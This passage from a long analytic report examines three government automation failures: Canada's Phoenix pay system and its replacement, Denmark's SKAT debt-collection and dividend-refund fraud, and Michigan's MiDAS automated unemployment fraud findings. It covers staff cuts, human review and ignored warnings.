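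The government did not need advisers to discover the systemic error behind this case, because the executives had themselves postponed the function that was supposed to process late acting pay automatically. That function did not arrive until March 2017, and even then 40 percent of acting-pay requests still needed some manual work. An adviser could have protected this employee, but the government had too few advisers to correct the cases by hand until the software could do it.

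### Departments that kept their advisers

The loss of advisers was probably not the whole explanation for the trouble with Phoenix. The 55 departments that kept their advisers were far better staffed. The audits' totals imply that each of these advisers served between 110 and 130 employees, compared with the 400 planned for Miramichi. But the Auditor General of Canada examined seven departments, including two with their own advisers, and all seven had significant difficulty sending Phoenix accurate information on time.

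This evidence is enough to reject the simplest version of the story, but it cannot show how much difference the advisers made. Two departments are a tiny sample, and the auditors' finding about them concerns the data they sent to Phoenix rather than how quickly they noticed or corrected its mistakes. The 51 percent error rate covers the whole government, and there is no separate figure for departments that had kept their advisers. There were also no backlog figures for the 55 departments until spring 2017, when the Treasury Board Secretariat, which acts for the government as employer, started to collect them.

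The two groups also differed from the start. The government had centralized the departments that used its standard personnel software or soon would, and many of the others had their own systems. A department with advisers could still have had more errors than one without them if it sent Phoenix worse data.

Local advisers could not fully protect a department, because they could not add missing functions to Phoenix and faced the same restrictions on access. Some departments found partial solutions. Correctional Service Canada, whose more than 7,000 correctional officers work complex shifts that Phoenix had not been designed for, adapted its own shift-work system to send data to Phoenix. Many others set up liaison offices where employees could get help with pay problems. Public Services and Procurement Canada partly reversed the centralization by opening new pay offices and giving 72 advisers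 in the centralized departments access to Phoenix.

### Lost staff or bad software?

The year before the launch offers the best chance to see the effect of losing staff separately from that of the new software. By January 2015 the pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, had finished hiring but was still using the old system. That July, each adviser could handle only about 150 files, compared with an earlier average of 184. The Auditor General of Canada attributed this largely to a lack of training and experience, since many of the old advisers had refused to move to New Brunswick. The centre's outstanding requests rose from 41,774 to 95,589 in the year to January 2016, although part of the increase came from departments still transferring files.

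How far output fell is uncertain. Dividing the 184,000 files by the 1,200 positions the government cut gives about 153 files per position, well below 184. Vacant positions might explain the difference. If they do not, the new advisers were barely slower than the old ones.

If the audit's averages are correct, a rough calculation suggests that most of the Miramichi centre's shortfall came from having too few advisers. At the old rate of 184 files each, 460 advisers could have handled about 84,600 files. At the rate observed in Miramichi, they could handle 69,000. The centre had to take on 184,000, so it was 115,000 short. Inexperience explains only about 15,600 of that shortfall. Even 460 experienced advisers could not have handled the remaining 99,400 files unless Phoenix made them much faster.

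This calculation understates the harm from both the software and the loss of expertise because it assumes that Phoenix neither helped nor hindered the advisers. Phoenix created extra work, and the workarounds probably required more experience than routine processing had. The two harms cannot be fully separated, because good software might have made the cuts workable, and a full staff of advisers might have kept the backlog smaller even with bad software.

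The Auditor General did not examine the decision to centralize the advisers, so the main evidence on it comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultants. They reported that the government had no formal process for departing advisers to pass on what they knew, and that a newcomer could take several years to master federal pay. They also heard that few people other than the advisers understood how complicated the work was. Their study was not an audit, and people looking back on a failed project may want to blame decisions that others made. The study also puts the planned cuts at over 700 positions, while the Auditor General puts them at 1,200. But its account of inexperienced staff fits the file counts from 2015.

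The consultants thought the government had made its changes in almost the reverse of a sensible order. In their view, it should have reformed its pay procedures first, then updated its personnel systems, and then built the new pay system and trained experienced advisers to use it. It should have cut adviser jobs only as the software saved work, and moved the remaining advisers to a central office last.

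Keeping the existing pay arrangements would also have been risky. Public servants had complained to ministers about long pay delays as early as 2007, and the old system was at risk of breaking down. Pay advisers were already leaving at an above-average rate, so some of their knowledge would have been lost even without Phoenix.

Rehiring was slow and expensive. By mid-2017 the government had hired, planned to hire or reassigned close to 1,400 people to deal with the pay problems, more than the number of positions it had cut, but the queue was still growing. This shows that the government could not quickly restore the capacity it had given up, but not that the extra staff were useless, since new advisers needed time to learn and the software was still faulty.

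### The backlog in 2026 and the move to Dayforce

On 30 September 2025, almost ten years after the launch, the pay centre still had a backlog of 233,653 transactions, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The backlog affected 133,619 employees, and two thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. The total had fallen from a peak of 447,080. The backlog includes only transactions that had missed the processing deadline, so it is not directly comparable with the 494,500 requests of 2017.

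In the 2024–25 financial year, 29 percent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay. About two thirds of the errors the auditors found were data entry mistakes, so people as well as software were still causing errors. The rest came from delays. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in May, gave an average pay accuracy of 98.4 percent for 2025. The two figures could be roughly compatible, because if 98.4 percent of individual payments are correct and errors fall at random, about 34 percent of employees will have at least one error over 26 paydays.

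The department's figures can still make the service look better than it is. When it measures how long a request takes, it doesn't count the time it spends waiting for another department to supply or correct documents, although the employee is waiting then too. The Auditor General of Canada warned that this could conceal bottlenecks.

People still do most of the processing. In the month to 25 March 2026, the centre's staff handled 79,000 transactions by hand and automation handled 25,000. Public Services and Procurement Canada expects AI to take on more of this work. Its deputy minister told the committee that the original project failed because the government underestimated how hard it would be to change the software and reorganize pay services at the same time.

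The government plans to replace Phoenix and more than 30 personnel systems with Dayforce, another commercial product, at a preliminary cost of more than C$4.2 billion. Departments will move in groups, starting with three in 2027–28, which is closer to what Gartner recommended in 2016. But the Treasury Board Secretariat has been slow to simplify the pay rules, including those for acting pay, so the government is again paying for custom additions. The May 2026 briefing lists nine, compared with hundreds in Phoenix.

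In January 2026 the department also shortened the schedule by about three years, so that every department would move to Dayforce by March 2031. It wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for so long. The Auditor General of Canada warned that this could leave less time to test Dayforce, train staff and clear the backlog, and that any errors still in the backlog could pass into the new system. New public-service job cuts could add to the backlog, because each departure requires settling final pay and unused leave. Global News reported in January that 2,273 members of one union had received notices since the November budget. The department planned to begin government-wide testing of Dayforce in the summer of 2026 and promised to involve public servants and their unions.

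## Denmark's tax agency: staff cut ahead of working software

On 1 November 2005 Denmark merged its state and municipal tax administrations into a single agency called SKAT. The government, like the planners of Phoenix, expected it to need fewer people. Boston Consulting Group's *Fusioneret skatteadministration* estimated how much SKAT could save, partly by cutting staff, while keeping its checks and service at the same level. In September 2006 the tax minister, Jensen, told parliament in *Svar på § 9 Spørgsmål 2* that the reductions would come through natural attrition. Attrition avoids layoffs, but retirements and outside job offers then determine which knowledge the agency loses.

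Seven years after the merger, the national auditors could not tell whether SKAT had kept up its work, including its checks, because successive ministers had not collected the information, according to DKNYT's *Skat mangler dokumentation for forbedring*. In a crisis plan that Folketinget, the Danish parliament, published in 2015, the tax minister admitted that SKAT's resources had fallen markedly and that the expected efficiency gains had not always followed. Two of SKAT's failures, in debt collection and dividend tax, became public that year.

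### EFI, the debt-collection system

EFI was a rule-based system, not AI, that collected unpaid taxes, fines and other public debts. SKAT's planned savings in debt collection depended on it, but the software was late and arrears grew. A tax minister told the Danish parliament in the 2012–13 session that the government had put extra resources into collection, partly because of the delay.

SKAT launched EFI in September 2013. The government later conceded to Folketinget that the system was faulty and incomplete at the time. According to a legal review that Folketinget published, its faults included making deductions from people who no longer owed anything and sending neither a warning nor a decision when it found no valid address for someone. People who lose part of their pay have good reason to complain, but without a letter they may not know which debt the deduction is for or how to contest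 it. The review also lists wage deductions of 0 percent, which few debtors would have reported.

In August 2015 a draft report by the consulting firm Accenture concluded that EFI and a connected system had fundamental faults that could never be repaired. According to DKNYT's *Rapport*, Accenture advised SKAT to stop using both. In September SKAT suspended all automatic collection, according to Folketinget's *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 656*, and the government decided to close EFI. The tax employees' union, Dansk Told & Skatteforbund, recalls that the public learned of the system's illegal practices from a leak of the government lawyers' preliminary conclusions. It is unclear how early SKAT's own debt collectors noticed the faults or whom they told. EFI is therefore better evidence of how hard a faulty system is to correct than of who notices the faults.

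SKAT set up a temporary unit to collect debts and clean up the records. While automatic collection was suspended, it collected less than before, according to a reply to Folketinget, the Danish parliament. It planned to phase in a new system from early 2017. Some of the bad records remained a decade after EFI ended. In a response to the audit of the 2024 accounts, Skatteministeriet, the tax ministry, acknowledged that some debts still contained errors or were of doubtful legal force.

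### How a false refund claim succeeded

When a Danish company pays a dividend, it normally withholds 27 percent as tax and sends this to the tax agency, SKAT. Shareholders in countries that have a tax treaty with Denmark can claim some or all of it back. *Beretning om SKATs forvaltning af og Skatteministeriets tilsyn med refusion af udbytteskat* (2016), a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, describes how SKAT handled these claims. The work involved little automation. A claimant filled in a form from SKAT's website and sent it to an official with evidence of owning the shares and a certificate from their home country's tax authority.

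The official checked that the attachments were there, that the form had a foreign tax authority's stamp and that the amount was correct under the treaty. Nobody checked whether the stamp was genuine, whether the claimant owned the shares or whether a company had withheld any tax on the claimant's behalf. In most cases SKAT could not have confirmed ownership from its own systems, because foreign investors usually held Danish shares in pooled accounts and SKAT knew only which bank owned the account.

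Suppose a foreign pension fund tells SKAT that it received 10 million kroner in dividends, and asks for 2.7 million kroner back because a treaty exempts it from Danish tax. It has never owned a Danish share, but the attachments look right and the arithmetic is correct, so SKAT pays. Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026) reports that the criminal case against the British hedge-fund manager Sanjay Shah involves 3,399 refund applications, on which SKAT paid 9.03 billion kroner, an average of about 2.66 million each.

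The software's one useful safeguard alerted the official when refunds connected with a company exceeded all the dividend tax that the company had paid in. If a company had paid in 100 million kroner and genuine investors claimed 10 million, false claims could take the other 90 million before the alert appeared. The alert was out of operation for some companies from 2013 to July 2015, and SKAT did not replace it with another check. In 2014, SKAT refunded 111 percent of the dividend tax that one company had paid.

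Rigsrevisionen's figures clearly show the growth in refunds. The totals below are the number of claims multiplied by the average claim. They exclude a separate scheme in which three banks submitted claims for their clients, but the last column covers both schemes.

| Year | Claims by form | Average claim (kroner) | Total (billion kroner) | All refunds as a share of dividend tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
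| 2010 | 6,019 | 37,113 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 2011 | 7,129 | 43,449 | 0.31 | 12% |
| 2012 | 10,302 | 39,618 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 2013 | 12,765 | 115,657 | 1.48 | 24% |
| 2014 | 16,374 | 252,318 | 4.13 | 46% |
| 2015, to 5 August | 12,041 | 681,007 | 8.20 | 49% |

The average claim grew eighteenfold, while the number of claims less than tripled between 2010 and 2014. SKAT noticed the extra paperwork, and in June 2015 it was training new staff to process it. Unless SKAT also changed the checks, the new staff would have paid the false claims faster.

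By February 2016 SKAT had reported 9.1 billion kroner of suspected fraud to prosecutors and was still looking for more. Bloomberg Tax's *Denmark Loses Suit Over Billions Lost to Cum-Ex Tax Trades* (2025) puts the loss at around 12 billion kroner, or $1.9 billion.

### Errors that nobody complains about

No one who lost money to the false refunds would notice. The foreign funds that claimed them gained, the companies and their real shareholders lost nothing, and the cost was spread in small amounts across Danish taxpayers. Taxpayers had no equivalent of the payslips that showed Canadian employees when Phoenix had underpaid them.

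People who are happy with an error in their favour do not complain or appeal, so the agency's own staff are almost the only people left to detect it. An appeals body greatly shortened the wait for a warning in the illustrative model, but it is little help with errors of this kind.

DKNYT's *It-fejl hos Skat betød manglende renteopkrævninger i to år* reports that a digital account system SKAT launched in 2013 failed to charge thousands of businesses interest for more than two years. The businesses had little incentive to point out the missing charges, although the omission may have made their annual accounts wrong.

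People outside the agency can also detect failures. A foreign authority eventually gave Denmark information about the false refunds, and creditors such as municipalities may notice when the state stops collecting their debts. Statistics can also reveal a problem that no single file shows. Rigsrevisionen concluded that very simple analyses of data SKAT already had would have pointed to the need for an investigation. This supports the rival hypothesis that records and analysis can do the work of experienced officials, if somebody looks at the results and asks questions.

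Investigating a small sample of claims would probably have been enough as well. SKAT's first report to the prosecutors covered 2,120 suspicious claims, about 4 percent of the roughly 51,500 it received by form from 2012 onwards. If officials had fully investigated a random one in 500, or about 100 claims, they could have expected to find four suspicious ones, with about a 1 percent chance of finding none. But a full investigation would have meant contacting foreign banks and tax authorities, because SKAT's own systems did not show who owned the shares.

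### What happened to the warnings

SKAT's problems with dividend refunds began before the agency existed. The Copenhagen tax region reported them in 2000, the tax ministry's internal auditors in 2005 and a SKAT working group in 2007. In October 2009 the ministry's top civil servant asked the internal auditors to investigate, because refunds to foreign shareholders in 2006–2008 had almost equalled or exceeded the tax withheld from them. The auditors' report of May 2010 noted that SKAT checked only whether the refund form was filled in correctly. The report did not address whether the strange totals might be a sign of fraud, but recorded a disagreement about whether the data were reliable enough to calculate them.

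In October 2011 a SKAT employee with detailed knowledge of dividend tax wrote to the ministry, warning that SKAT could not check who owned many of the shares and might refund the same tax twice. The ministry replied that it was working intensively on a solution through the OECD, which was designing a system to charge foreign shareholders the right tax from the start. In November the employee wrote again, objecting that this would take a very long time and that SKAT was paying refunds blindly. The employee received no answer, and the suspected fraud began in 2012.

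The internal auditors tried again in 2013 and recommended better protection against unjustified refunds. They marked this point yellow, for a significant weakness, while five others in the same report were red. SKAT promised to find out by the end of 2013 whether it could add more checks, but postponed the deadline three times. At the end of 2014 its directors closed the matter by referring to the OECD project, without having changed the controls.

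In May 2015 SKAT paid out 4.2 billion kroner in refunds, three times as much as in the same month a year earlier. It told the ministry that the increase came from American pension funds buying into Danish companies. SKAT had repeatedly given this explanation since 2014 without any evidence, and the explanation turned out to be wrong. The ministry never asked for proof. It checked the monthly revenue figures through a "visual check" by four officials in turn, ending with the top civil servant.

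The ministry later argued that the employee's letters did not indicate fraud, and that the connection between scattered pieces of information was not obvious at the time. It also pointed out that Rigsrevisionen had received the same internal audits without giving a stronger warning. Rigsrevisionen agreed that the letters alone were not evidence of fraud, but thought the ministry should have taken them seriously. Officials who cannot see who owns the shares can rarely prove that a claim is false, so a ministry that waits for proof will miss most useful warnings.

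SKAT stopped the refunds on 6 August 2015. It did so because of information that a foreign authority supplied in July and August, according to a notice to parliament available from Altinget. SKAT paid out another 3.2 billion kroner after it first received outside information. Its refunds for the year rose by only 2.7 billion between the end of June and the stop, from 6.6 billion to 9.3 billion, which suggests that the first tip came in June. Lauritzen (2016), then tax minister, explained in his reply *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 283* that SKAT could not at first confirm or rule out fraud by searching its systems. Rigsrevisionen thought SKAT should have paused payments anyway, since the law gave it six months to pay a properly documented claim before owing interest.

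### Did the staff cuts cause the losses?

The tax employees' union calls the dividend case a symptom of government cuts to SKAT's resources. The union has an interest in that conclusion, and officials reported the weak controls five years before the merger, which counts against the simplest version of it. SKAT also had no written procedure for verifying claims, so its officials did not skip the checks for lack of time. The cuts could still have mattered by leaving fewer people to build better controls, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that managers ignored warnings.

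Management is the stronger explanation. In April 2013 SKAT reorganized and divided dividend tax among four directorates, according to official inquiry documents published by the justice ministry (Justitsministeriet, 2021). Rigsrevisionen found that none of them was responsible for the whole process. Internal auditors had already complained of divided responsibility in 2010, so the reorganization did not create the problem, but it did not solve it either. Repeated restructuring may also have made past warnings easier to forget, as the research on institutional memory would suggest. Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning til Statsrevisorerne om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring* (2015) also criticized the tax ministry for supervising SKAT less closely than the risks required, even though the ministry itself had identified a need for more supervision.

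In December 2024, a Danish court sentenced Sanjay Shah to 12 years in prison after finding that his companies had never owned the shares. It rejected his argument, which he maintains, that he merely exploited a legal loophole. His appeal began in November 2026. There were legal gaps elsewhere, such as SKAT's lack of authority to delegate checks to the three banks, which it had done anyway. But from 2013, new rules allowed SKAT to match refund claims for listed shares against the tax withheld, and it had still not started doing this in 2015.

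Organized fraud explains why the losses grew so fast after 2012, although the controls had already been weak for at least a decade. The controls were still at fault, because their purpose was to stop false claims. The dividend case is therefore mostly about warnings that reached the right ministry and had no effect. EFI is closer to the Canadian case, because SKAT had counted on software to save work and then had to go back to collecting debts by hand.

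### Rebuilding the agency and suing for the money

After 2015 the government began to spend more on tax administration. Special Control, a SKAT unit that prepared cases for the police, grew from about 100 employees at its creation to about 140 after the scandal and later to about 200. One of its managers testified that, as far as she knew, the unit had no dividend cases before the summer of 2015 (Justitsministeriet, 2021). Skatteministeriet og Finansministeriet's *Kommissorium for Ekspertudvalget for en flerårsaftale for skattevæsenet* (2020) asked a committee to plan several years of stable funding and called for calm, resources and realism.

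The government also broke up SKAT. *Repræsentantskabsmøde 2025 Beretning* (2025), a report by the union Dansk Told & Skatteforbund, places the new structure's start seven years earlier, which would be 2018. By June 2026 it consisted of seven agencies under one legal authority, according to B.T.'s *Minister vil orientere Folketinget om to sager i Skatteforvaltningen* (2026). Specialized agencies may give each task a clear owner, but dividing dividend tax among directorates had not helped SKAT. The benefit therefore depends on whether one agency controls the whole process.

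Checks on dividend refunds remain incomplete. DKNYT's *Refusion af udbytteskat er fortsat fuld af fejl* reports that the tax agency gave up systematic checks of small and medium-sized claims. The agency calculated that eliminating an estimated 122 million kroner of errors would cost about 350 million. The decision is sensible if the estimate is right, but an estimate based on known errors leaves out any new fraud. In 2010 SKAT paid only about 220 million kroner on all the claims it received by form, so spending 350 million on checks would have looked wasteful then too. Checking a random sample would cost much less and could still show whether the estimate was out of date.

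In 2021 the government proposed withholding the correct tax at the start instead of refunding it later. The tax minister had promised that this would make the earlier type of fraud impossible, but members of parliament doubted it, as their question shows (Bødskov, 2021, *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 477*).

Denmark also sued in London to recover the money, alleging that Sanjay Shah and dozens of other people and companies had misled SKAT into paying refunds between mid-2012 and mid-2015. Mr Justice Andrew Baker dismissed the claims on 2 October 2025, according to the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025). He held that none of the refund claims was valid under Danish law, but also that SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", as Hedgeweek's *Danish tax authority loses $1.9bn London cum-ex tax fraud case* reports. 3VB, the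 barristers' chambers that represented some of the defendants, explains that Denmark lost because the defendants had not made the implied statements it alleged, and because such statements had not induced SKAT to pay.

Civil courts in other countries have sided with Denmark. The tax agency appealed the London ruling in February 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case from 9 to 16 March 2027, according to B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (2026). If the judgment stands, an agency that checks almost nothing may find it harder both to notice that something is wrong and to recover what it paid out.

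The government set up a commission of inquiry into SKAT in 2017 and later added the dividend case to the inquiry. By October 2026 the commission had questioned 163 people and received about 56 million electronic files but had not delivered its final report. B.T.'s *Udgifter til undersøgelse af Skat nærmer sig en halv milliard kroner* (2026) puts the expected cost at 467 million kroner and reports that work on the last chapters will continue into early 2027.

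## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: decisions without human review

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, mostly wrongly. The state could begin collecting penalties without an official opening the file. The software, the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), was a rule-based system, not modern AI. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, it issued fraud findings with no human decision. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that a state document described MiDAS as designed to run without human intervention.

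The older process also had serious faults. State auditors estimated that the agency's failure to catch overpayments and fraud during the recession had cost $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011).

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a nonprofit legal clinic for unemployed workers, explained the process in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*. A claimant chose answers from a fixed list, with little room to explain anything unusual. The employer received its own questionnaire. If the two accounts differed, the program treated the difference as possible fraud by the claimant, never by the employer. It then sent the claimant a second questionnaire, and if it registered no reply within 10 days, it issued a finding of fraud. The claimant had 30 days to appeal before the debt went to collection, and the state could then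 take money from wages and tax refunds.

Many people never saw the notices. Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a union federation's summary of a state audit, describes notices sent to obscure online mailboxes, often months late. Some of Gray's clients first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund. The program treated a lack of response as evidence of fraud, although people who had found work had little reason to keep checking an old benefits account.

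People who replied could still be found to have committed fraud. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a separate document system that MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015.

The mismatch could be trivial. Northern Express describes a woman whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week. Such a mismatch may cost the state nothing. At the time, claimants lost 40 cents in benefits for every dollar they earned. Suppose a claimant entitled to $300 a week earns $200 in the first week and $100 in the second, but reports $150 for each. She receives $240 twice, or $480. Correct reports would have given her $220 and then $260, which is also $480. An official who added up the two weeks would recognize an honest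 simplification, but a program that checked only the first week would treat $50 as hidden earnings.

Michigan charged a fraud penalty of four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so a $2,000 overpayment could become a $10,000 debt. The woman in the Northern Express report had collected $2,000, but the state demanded $9,000 and took her tax refund.

The agency also averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, a method that Australia's Robodebt scheme also used. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they truthfully reported no income.

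Other accusations arose because information had gone missing. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to serious problems in moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had truthfully told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013. MiDAS still produced a fraud finding, which suggests that the program could not read his report. At his hearing, the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud.

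### Did MiDAS cause the job cuts?

The agency cut about a third of its staff a year before MiDAS launched. It had about 1,200 employees in the summer of 2012 (WNMU-FM, *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off*, 2012). It let 177 temporary workers go in August and planned to lay off 255 permanent employees on 1 October, which would leave about 800 (Wyant, *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, 2012). DeSantis (*Employers*, 2013) puts total layoffs at 450.

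Michigan cut its unemployment staff mainly because its federal funding fell. The federal government pays states to administer unemployment benefits, and pays less when fewer people claim them. Michigan's caseload had halved since 2009. About half of all states faced similar reductions, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012). Michigan would therefore probably have cut staff even without MiDAS. But CBS News' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (2012) reported that state officials also said technology and online services would streamline the work. The prospect of new software may have made the cuts easier to accept.

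The layoffs left the remaining staff with more to do, even though the caseload had fallen. At the end of August 2012, about 167,000 people were receiving benefits, or roughly 140 for each of the 1,200 employees and 210 for each of the 800 who would remain. The agency received more than a million calls that month and answered fewer than a tenth of them. One laid-off claims examiner told reporters that he had to call 15 times about his own claim. The people MiDAS later accused therefore had to contest the findings with an agency that was already very hard to reach.

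It is unclear how many of the departing employees had worked on fraud, but the cuts did not force the agency to give up human review. MiDAS decided about 40,000 unappealed fraud cases by itself. If an official had spent half a day on each, the work would have taken about 50 full-time employees over the 22 months, or 6 percent of the remaining staff. Based on the average saving per layoff, employing them would have cost about $4 million a year, while the state later had to refund $20.8 million.

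### Error rates with and without human involvement

Michigan Public's *State review* reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, and 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. It then reviewed cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had played some part. The agency published interim results for the second group in May (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017) and final results for both groups in August (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

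| Review | Type of case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2016 | Computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final totals appear to include the earlier reviews, so adding the rows would probably count some cases twice. The best-known reversal rate, 93 percent, covers only the first 22,427 cases. Across the final review, the agency reversed 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70 percent.

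In January 2017 the agency said that staff had some involvement in all of the roughly 30,000 cases left over from its first review. That would leave only about 22,000 cases decided by computer alone, but the final review counted 40,195. The agency must have either found more cases or reclassified some that it had said involved staff. If many of the reclassified cases had received only a token human step, the earlier description exaggerated how much checking staff had done.

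On the final figures, 44 percent of the findings that an investigator had handled were wrong, about half the rate for those the computer made alone. This could mean that investigators caught a great many false accusations. Suppose the computer sent them the same mix of cases that it decided alone, in which 85 of every 100 accusations were false. If investigators upheld all 15 true accusations and 44 percent of their findings were wrong, they would have upheld about 12 false accusations and dismissed the other 73, or 86 percent of the false ones. The review would not show this because it covered only people whom the state had penalized, which excluded the cases that investigators dismissed.

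But the gap in error rates could also arise even if investigators caught no mistakes. The computer might have decided cases alone when nobody replied, and referred cases to staff when there was more evidence to examine. If 56 percent of the referred cases involved real fraud, investigators who approved every one would have had an error rate of 44 percent. Because the agency did not assign cases at random, the true benefit of human review lies between none of the gap and all of it. An experiment that gives reviewers identical cases could separate the two explanations.

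The agency reversed nearly half the findings even when people had been involved in making them. One possible reason is quarterly averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The original case had relied on it in 72 percent of the interim review's reversals. Investigators who accepted an average as proof of weekly earnings would have repeated the computer's mistake, however carefully they read the file. The other reversals, about 13 percent of the cases in that review, included some errors that an investigator could have caught. In 5 percent of the reversals, about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment and so there could be no fraud.

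A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had received the right amount. The agency said that in most cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It also automatically reversed cases based on averaged earnings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so a few of those claimants may have been guilty. These qualifications apply to both groups and do not excuse the original findings, because the state had penalized people for dishonesty it could not prove.

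### Who noticed, and how long it took

Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency, identified the problem early. On 29 April 2014, seven months after the launch, Judge Winston Wheaton attributed the finding against Kester to a "glitch" in MiDAS. In July, Judge Nancy Bondar blamed the system's inability to read the information a claimant had supplied. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, reported in May that staff often could no longer find the original documents for cases transferred from the mainframe, though most of what CSG wrote about MiDAS praised its efficiency.

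The agency kept using MiDAS without human review for another 15 months. If the agency issued wrong findings at a steady rate, about 30,000 of the 43,928 it eventually reversed came after Wheaton's decision.

A successful appeal cancelled one person's penalty but did not change the program. By the agency's count, only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 percent of the total, had gone through appeals. Agency staff took part in some hearings, and some of them admitted that the agency was wrong, so the officials who saw these cases could recognize the errors. But nothing connected the hearings to the people who could change the software.

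Legal clinics saw the pattern across many clients. Gray estimated that over 90 percent of the accused people he dealt with were innocent, close to the rate the state later found in its first review. He and a colleague sent a report to the US Department of Labor, probably in 2015. He also tried to contact the agency but got no response. By then, so many people wanted help that his clinic had stopped taking new clients.

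Reporters took longer. The Detroit Metro Times published "Criminalizing the Unemployed" in July 2015, 21 months after the launch, and FOX 17, a television station in western Michigan, ran a series on the false accusations. The agency ended fully automated findings that August. The state auditor reported on MiDAS in February 2016, 28 months after the launch and six months after that change. In a second report, covered that April in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the auditor concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

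Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, demanded a review of every case once the 93 percent figure became public, more than three years after the launch. His demand came too late to help detect the fault, but it helped correct it. In January 2017 the agency announced that it was reviewing the remaining cases, and its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) acknowledged his role.

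Checking the accounts could have alerted the state to the problem sooner. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Better detection might have explained the increase, but reviewing a small sample of files would have shown whether it did. The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget, and the money may also have made managers and legislators less eager to investigate.

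By 2017 the agency had trouble explaining what had happened. When the Free Press asked whether it had failed to import data correctly, a spokesman said that most of the leadership had changed since then and that the new managers were trying to find out, but he never gave an answer.

### The human-verification law

In December 2016 the legislature banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. Under Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), an employee or agent of the agency must "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional. The rule took effect in April 2017 and was still in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* in October 2025. It does not specify how long the employee must spend on a case, what they must look at or how they should record their reasoning. An official with many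 cases waiting could formally comply by accepting the computer's finding each time, much as Dutch grants officials once pressed a button to accept each proposed decision.

The same act contains a lesser-known rule that may protect claimants more. For benefit years beginning on or after 1 May 2017, the agency must have the employer's weekly wage figures before it can find fraud based on unreported earnings. Averaging accounted for most of the errors that staff let through in the interim review, so a human check without better evidence would have left much of the problem unsolved.

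The agency also settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017. It agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to delay collection during appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). These changes made findings easier to contest, which human review alone does not guarantee.

Compensation took much longer. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017 (Michigan Public, 2017). In February 2019 it was still trying to find about 500 people it owed refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). A separate class action, *Bauserman*, ended with a $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*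 reports that it covered about 3,000 people, which works out at under $7,000 each before any legal fees. Some people MiDAS had accused had lost homes or gone bankrupt.

### Later errors and the replacement system

The agency kept MiDAS after 2015, with people making the fraud decisions, and its later mistakes often favoured claimants. Gray became director of the agency and led it during the first months of the pandemic, when it removed fraud controls from MiDAS to handle a surge in claims faster. Bridge Michigan reports that auditors estimated the agency paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, though new federal rules and the number of claims contributed. Auditors later found that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly and set fraud penalties too low about half the time, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. As with the Danish dividend refunds,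 the people who gained had no reason to complain, so only an audit found the error.

In November 2022, the agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS and hoped to have the new system by 2025. It launched the replacement, MiUI, on 9 November 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that officials want to automate routine work so that staff can give more attention to complicated claims. That could improve human review if new staff still handle enough ordinary claims to recognize unusual ones. However, people can no longer file a new claim by telephone, so officials have one less opportunity to hear a claimant's own account.

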